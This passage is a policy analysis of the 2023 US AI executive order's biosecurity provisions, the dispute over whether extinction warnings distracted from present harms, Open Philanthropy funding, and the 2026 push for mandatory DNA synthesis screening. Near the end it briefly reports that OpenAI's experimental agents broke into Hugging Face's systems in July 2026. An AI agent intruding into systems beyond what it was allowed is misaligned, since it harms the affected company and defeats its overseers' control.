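The order's breadth does not rebut the critics' original charge, which was about Congress. A president can assign 150 tasks to more than 50 agencies and offices in one day, but the Senate must find floor time for each bill, and a senator's office may have only one or two people who follow technology. If one of them spends a month on AI and pandemics, the office may well do less on privacy that month, even if nobody there thinks privacy is unimportant.

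Members of both parties introduced bills in 2023 on election deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy technology, so the subjects had not disappeared. But introducing a bill takes little effort and most bills never receive a vote, so these bills are weak evidence of how much attention the subjects received. Congress's failure to pass a general privacy law that year is equally weak evidence of distraction, because it had also failed to pass one in earlier years, before anyone in Washington was talking about chatbots and pandemics.

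A fair test would compare Senate offices that hosted a Horizon fellow with similar offices that did not, and count hearings, questions and bills on biological catastrophe and on present harms before and after the fellow arrived. None of the published accounts of the fellowship makes this comparison. Some fellows worked on present harms, so the result is not obvious.

### Did the public stop worrying about present harms?

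The evidence about ordinary people is clearer and comes from survey experiments. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online between February and June 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would react to the subject rather than the writing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how serious their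 impact would be.

As intended, the catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third study was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In every group of the third study, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

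One result does support the critics. In the second study, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third study, which was larger, found ratings 0.11 points higher, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45. A rough calculation from these two figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4. If the third study is right, a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely, though a small one is possible.

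It isn't clear why the two studies had different results. The second included Britons, and each participant rated one statement of each kind. The third included only Americans, who rated every statement. Either change could have affected the answers, or the earlier result could have been chance.

Some readers drew stronger conclusions than the data support. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong by a writer sympathetic to concern about catastrophe, treats the distraction claim as tested and shown to be false. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

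The design also makes distraction hard to detect. Someone filling in a rating scale can give every problem the highest score, but a Senate committee has to choose which hearings to hold first. The participants also read the headlines only once and answered soon afterwards, which is a poor approximation of months of alarming news. Although the experiments tested fear of AI in general, Hoes and Gilardi describe the existential narrative mainly as a story about systems escaping human control. People might react differently to a story about a terrorist using a chatbot.

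Other evidence also suggests that catastrophe never held much of the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people, and that concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups that want the public to demand regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which warnings work and none to overstate the effect of extinction warnings.

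Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were also more frequent after the publicity about extinction in spring 2023 than in the months before. This rules out a collapse of interest in those topics, but interest in AI was growing generally, so the searches may have risen less than they would have without the publicity.

### Did the money move?

Groups that work on present harms did not obviously lose funding. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the large AI companies, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year over the same period. On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, ten American foundations said they would give more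 than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, though they did not say how quickly.

These figures cover only a few recipients, and foundations often take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of these grants before the publicity about extinction. The groups might have received even more without that publicity. But Open Philanthropy's money was probably never available to them, because the foundation would more likely have spent the money it gave RAND on another of its usual causes than on work on biased software.

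The difference in scale is more important. Ford's three-year grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was about an eighth of what Open Philanthropy gave RAND in October 2023 alone. A well-funded side can pay for more researchers, briefings and fellows, and so take up more of officials' time, even if its opponents lose no funding. This is the most plausible version of the distraction argument, but neither grant totals nor opinion surveys can test it.

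Public spending is even harder to compare. Agencies had to do most of the work within their existing budgets, which do not list the cost of an official's time on DNA screening separately.

### Is a biological attack a present harm or a future one?

The critics class biological misuse as a distant danger, and so do some neutral observers. Stanford HAI, for example, describes bioweapons as one of the "longer term national security risks". On that view, all the time officials spent on the biology provisions went to future risks.

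People who work on biosecurity can object that DNA screening already has gaps, even if the disaster has not happened. The critics VentureBeat describes count cybersecurity as a present risk, presumably because hackers have attacked hospitals before, although the risk of another attack also concerns the future. They seem to call a harm "present" if somebody has already demonstrated it.

The order's biology provisions differ in how speculative they are. People have attempted biological attacks without AI, so DNA screening is closer to ordinary crime prevention than to speculation about superhuman machines. The reporting threshold for biological models is much more speculative, because it guards against abilities that no model had been shown to have when Biden signed the order.

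The two sides therefore disagree more about how much evidence officials should have before spending time on a danger than about timing. If chatbots and design tools gave attackers no real help, the work on them was a waste even if it didn't come at the expense of any privacy rule. But few of the critics would still call the subject a distraction if these tools could help someone start a pandemic.

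## How did Congress and later administrations respond, and did the measures survive?

President Trump's administration ended the order's mandatory reporting on large AI models but kept the policy of tying research grants to DNA screening. By the summer of 2026, Congress had still not passed a law requiring DNA makers to screen, although the heads of rival AI companies were asking for one. Senator Cruz also asked RAND to explain its role in the order, but RAND does not appear to have answered publicly.

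### Congress's first letters

On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the standards institute NIST asking it to take care in funding research through its new AI Safety Institute. Representative Foushee's office announced the letter in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023). The letter was sent a day or two before Politico published its article on RAND and the order, so it cannot have been a response to that article. It also concerned public funding for researchers, a separate issue from the private funding at the center of the dispute over the order.

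A second letter gets less attention but has more to do with biology. On 1 April 2024, five Republicans and five Democrats urged the White House science office to publish the DNA screening framework that the order had called for, according to the law firm Akin Gump's notice *Bicameral Letter Issued to OSTP Director on Establishing Biosecurity Guardrails* (2024). They also asked for money for screening infrastructure. The office published the framework four weeks later, but it was due then anyway, so the letter may not have affected the timing.

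The letter is better evidence of who supported screening. Half of its signatories were Republicans, though the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee would attack the order that September. *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*, from Representative Brownley's office, includes endorsements from the head of Aclid, which sells screening software, and a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Both organisations appear again in the 2026 campaign.

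### What Cruz asked RAND

In his 2024 letters to federal agencies, Cruz complained that AI fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders", a remark that the Washington Examiner quotes, and he mentioned Dustin Moskovitz by name. His letter to Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, gave RAND two weeks to answer. The letter and the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), a summary of it, set out five requests:

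1. Explain in detail what RAND did in drafting the order.
2. Identify everyone at RAND who had advised the government on the order before its publication, as well as recent recruits from government and anyone whom another organisation was also paying.
3. List federal grants and contracts on misinformation or AI since January 2021.
4. List all meetings with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023.
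5. Hand over all documents and research that RAND had given the government since January 2021.

An honest account of the drafting, with the names and the list of meetings, would have answered most of the open questions about RAND's role. The demand for all documents was much less practical, because RAND works mainly for public bodies and would have had to collect nearly four years of its ordinary output in two weeks.

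Most of Cruz's argument was about online speech. He described Section 4 as a plan "to control speech" and linked it to the government's earlier pressure on social media companies. As evidence, he cited a RAND report on tracking false information in virtual worlds and two contracts, from 2021 and 2022, under which RAND studied misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. These show that RAND researched misinformation for the government, but they don't show who drafted the order.

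Cruz also cited a RAND paper that recommended rules on how AI companies moderate content. RAND published it in April 2024, almost six months after Biden signed the order, so it is poor evidence of what RAND had wanted the order to contain. Cruz quoted a passage in which the researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and asked Congress to consider permanent laws. Trump revoked the order nine months after the paper came out.

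Neither Cruz nor RAND appears to have published a reply. Cruz was in the minority party when he wrote to RAND and could not force it to answer. He became the committee's chairman in January 2025, which gave him more power to demand documents, but the drafts and emails that would settle the question have not become public. RAND came closest to answering in a 2025 statement to Fox News, in which it denied that Matheny had any role in the drafting.

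### Which biology provisions survived?

Revoking the order ended its instructions but did not undo finished work. The Homeland Security report on AI and weapons and the screening framework both dated from April 2024, and the National Academies published their study after the revocation. Trump's officials could still withdraw or ignore any of this work, and they treated the main provisions differently from one another.

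| Provision of the 2023 order | Position after January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on the largest AI models | Dropped. Several companies let the Commerce Department test their models under voluntary agreements |
| Lower reporting threshold for biological models | Dropped, with no obvious replacement |
| DNA screening as a condition of research grants | Kept. A Trump order renewed it in May 2025 |
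| National Academies study | Finished and published in 2025 |
| Security reviews of government data | Unclear. They were due two days after the order ended |

The renewal came in *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an order Trump signed on 5 May 2025. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) praised the order for making it harder for "bad actors" to obtain the genetic material for deadly pathogens, though the group was lobbying the science office at the time and had a reason to flatter the president. Its paper also shows that outsiders were still advising on the screening framework's contents two months after Trump signed the order. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, also covered biosecurity.

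In June 2026, more than a year after the order of May 2025, Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* still described screening by DNA makers as voluntary. That is consistent with the condition on grants, which does not oblige any maker to screen. The same month, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) released a letter to the science office warning that some makers might not check customers thoroughly or keep records of past orders. The letter also restated what Biden's order had required before Trump revoked it 17 months earlier.

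Congress could close the gap with the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in February 2026. The bill would require sellers to screen both orders and customers, with an exemption for clearly harmless material. But in August, Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, a policy brief from Johns Hopkins University, counted congressional gridlock among the main obstacles and was still proposing ways to create enforceable rules, including through the government's own purchasing. She also thought foreign companies might adopt screening without a treaty if makers had to meet American standards to sell in the United States.

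The reporting duty was not revived. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their models for national security risks before release. The government may therefore have learned more about some chatbots in 2026 than it would have under the 2023 order, which required only the results of companies' own tests. But such agreements are voluntary, and none of the five companies mainly develops biological models, which the lower threshold was meant to cover.

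In the spring of 2026 the White House considered going further. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it considered capable of finding and exploiting serious software flaws, and Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves medicines. The resulting order, issued on 2 June, dealt with cybersecurity, not biology. It invited but did not require companies to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days.

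### Was the change of government a fair test?

DNA screening survived Biden's departure, which suggests that the biology provisions did not rest only on the access that Open Philanthropy's grantees had to his White House. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was openly hostile to people in this network. He had already accused Open Philanthropy of paying for alarm about AI. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported his charge that Anthropic had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", and Digital Journal reported his accusation that the company retained staff close to the Democrats to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda". The White House could easily have dropped screening if it had seen it as part of that agenda.

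The network also had access to Republicans, so Sacks's views do not make the test a clean one. The Washington Examiner counted more Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices than in Democratic ones, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had recruited fellows too. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow while his office was writing letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren about chip exports to China. His office did not reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with his later bill on the subject. Ben Buchanan pointed out that Trump, like Biden, had hired AI experts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. This means the change of president did not remove the network from Washington, though none of it shows that a fellow or a RAND researcher worked on the May 2025 order.

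Outside groups other than the network also had access. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the administration, argues that Silicon Valley's elite shaped Trump's AI policy, and notes that Sacks stayed in his post until March 2026. CSIS, a less partisan source, reports that objections from technology executives helped delay the June 2026 order. The government's early access was cut from 90 days in a leaked draft to 30 in the final text. Nobody has published comparable evidence that a company weakened a particular clause of the 2023 order.

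Republicans also had their own reasons to want controls on biology. Many suspected that the COVID-19 pandemic had begun with a laboratory accident, and someone with that suspicion could support DNA screening without having a view on chatbots. In his letter to RAND, Cruz complained that the Biden administration had got posts about the lab-accident theory removed from social media. The May 2025 order was about biological research in general, as its title indicates.

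The loss of the reporting duty is harder to interpret. It would be expected if a few advisers had put the duty into the order and nobody else wanted it, but also if the administration opposed new duties on AI companies, whoever had suggested them. The lower threshold for biological models was the provision most likely to have depended on one adviser's suggestion, but it was removed along with everything else in that part of the order, so its removal is not evidence of who proposed it.

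Chip export controls fared worse than DNA screening, even though they had the best-documented link to the network. Buchanan helped restrict chip exports from inside the White House, and according to the Washington Examiner, Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep the controls. The administration still rescinded the rule. DNA screening survived, though it has no documented author in the network. This difference would be expected if screening had support from elsewhere, but it is only one comparison, and chip makers had strong commercial reasons to fight export controls.

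### The letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, dozens of scientists, company heads and former officials published an open letter asking for a law on DNA screening. *Open Letter* (2026), an article in the biotechnology trade publication GEN, names two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, as the letter's main organisers. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta.

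The full text, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), contains four main requests:

- DNA makers should have to check orders for dangerous sequences and confirm that customers are legitimate.
- The same checks should apply to manufacturers of machines that make DNA.
- Makers should keep records, so that investigators can trace a dangerous sequence even if screening misses it.
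- Congress should act during its current session, and states should consider using existing federal and industry guidelines for rules of their own.

These requests go well beyond the 2023 order and are closer to the legal duties that Jeff Alstott had proposed to the Senate. Recordkeeping would also let investigators piece orders together afterwards if an attacker had split a dangerous gene among several, none of which looked suspicious alone.

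The signatories' claims about AI were more cautious than some of the early warnings. They wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, but that the evidence about present danger is "genuinely mixed". This is a fair summary, since chatbots had done better on written tests than in the laboratory trial with beginners. The signatories added that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

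### Vindication or industry influence?

Supporters of the 2023 provisions can treat the list of signatories as vindication. It includes Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book sceptical of many claims about AI, as well as the economist Alex Tabarrok, the head of the conservative think tank American Compass and a former White House director of biosecurity. They have nothing obvious to gain from pleasing Open Philanthropy or Anthropic, and their support makes it harder to dismiss screening as one donor's project.

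As with the warnings of 2023, some of the signatories already shared funders, employers or evidence, so not all the signatures are independent. The founders of Sentinel Bio signed, and their organisation had helped to pay for the laboratory trial. Another signatory was David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design, a field in which Open Philanthropy had funded prize-winning research. The director of the centre at Johns Hopkins where Hopkins works also signed.

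A critic would also notice that in their letter, the AI companies' leaders asked Congress for a strict rule for DNA makers but not for any duty on AI developers to test their models or report on them. This fits the AI ethics researcher's complaint to Wei and colleagues about companies directing regulation elsewhere. The letter came out one day after the White House issued its softened order on AI and cybersecurity, which gave the industry as a whole a gentler rule. CSIS does not name the executives who had objected to the earlier draft, so they may not be the people who signed the letter.

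OpenAI and Anthropic both support DNA screening, although their political spending shows how much they disagree about rules for AI. According to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman is among the funders of Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest political fund. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a fund set up to oppose it. The two funds backed opposite sides in the New York primary campaign of Alex Bores, who wrote that state's AI safety law. The companies may agree on DNA screening because it is good policy, or because it burdens neither company.

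DNA makers had more at stake, because a law would remove the price advantage of competitors that do not screen. Eight of the signatories worked for three DNA makers, Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies and ATUM, and one of them chaired the board of the industry's screening consortium. The head of Aclid, who had endorsed the 2024 letter to the science office, also signed this one, and a law would increase demand for his software.

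Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue that a uniform rule would prevent regulatory capture. Free, open-source screening software is now available, so a small maker need not buy an expensive system to comply. If free software cut the annual cost of screening for the hypothetical small maker with 10,000 orders a year from $100,000 to $20,000, with most of the remaining cost going to staff who check customers, the cost per order would fall from $10 to $2. Hovde and colleagues also cite a UK analysis in which each £1 spent on screening yielded about £3.50 in security benefits, and they expect a broadly similar result in the United States. Any such figure depends heavily on the likelihood of a rare and terrible attack, which nobody knows with much confidence.

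Two of these three researchers worked for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which was campaigning for the policy, so their confidence is unsurprising. Hopkins also supports screening but lists regulatory capture among its challenges. Large DNA makers could still influence the details of the rules, for example by persuading officials to adopt a technical standard that suits systems they already own. Her proposal to expand the American industry that sells screening to DNA makers would also create more companies with an interest in keeping the rules.

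The policy has probably earned its wide support, though the companies' interests help explain what the letter leaves out. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had stopped a series of attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons, according to The New Republic. It suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and people with political motives. Anthropic is an interested party, and it described attempts, not successes. But if the announcement is accurate, the letter's omission matters, because part of the problem lies with the chatbots themselves and the government would not learn about it by checking DNA orders.

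### The accusation in 2026

As the policy gained supporters, complaints about donors shifted away from biology. The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, published its report on Buchanan's hiring in April 2026. The hiring documents are the best evidence in any of the later press investigations because they are official records, but they concern staffing, not biology. The newspaper acknowledges that Buchanan's ties to CSET do not mean CSET's donors dictated his opinions.

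In September the same outlet published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which said that the company's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion column in the conservative outlet The Blaze, made a similar complaint about Moskovitz's support for the Tarbell Center, which places journalists who cover AI in newsrooms. The column also listed former Biden officials whom Anthropic had recruited. Readers have good reason to want to know who funds journalism and think tanks, but these payments went to newsrooms and campaigners, not to people drafting federal rules.

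The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper at Stanford, made the broadest accusation. It described a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for slowing AI development after OpenAI's experimental agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. It linked campaigners, investigators and politicians to the movement through former jobs, donations, friendships and accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many of the financial links are specific enough to check. But a forum account shows only that someone joined a website, and the newspaper even counted one organisation's account as a connection.

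Its best evidence concerns Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September and publicly warned about AI. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his statement from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. Someone had clearly arranged the publicity in advance, and Wilcox reports that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for him. But people often plan how to announce a resignation, and doing so does not show that Coxon was insincere or that anyone told him what to say. The Stanford Review concedes that a slowdown "could very well serve to mitigate existential risk". It does not discuss the 2023 order or biosecurity.
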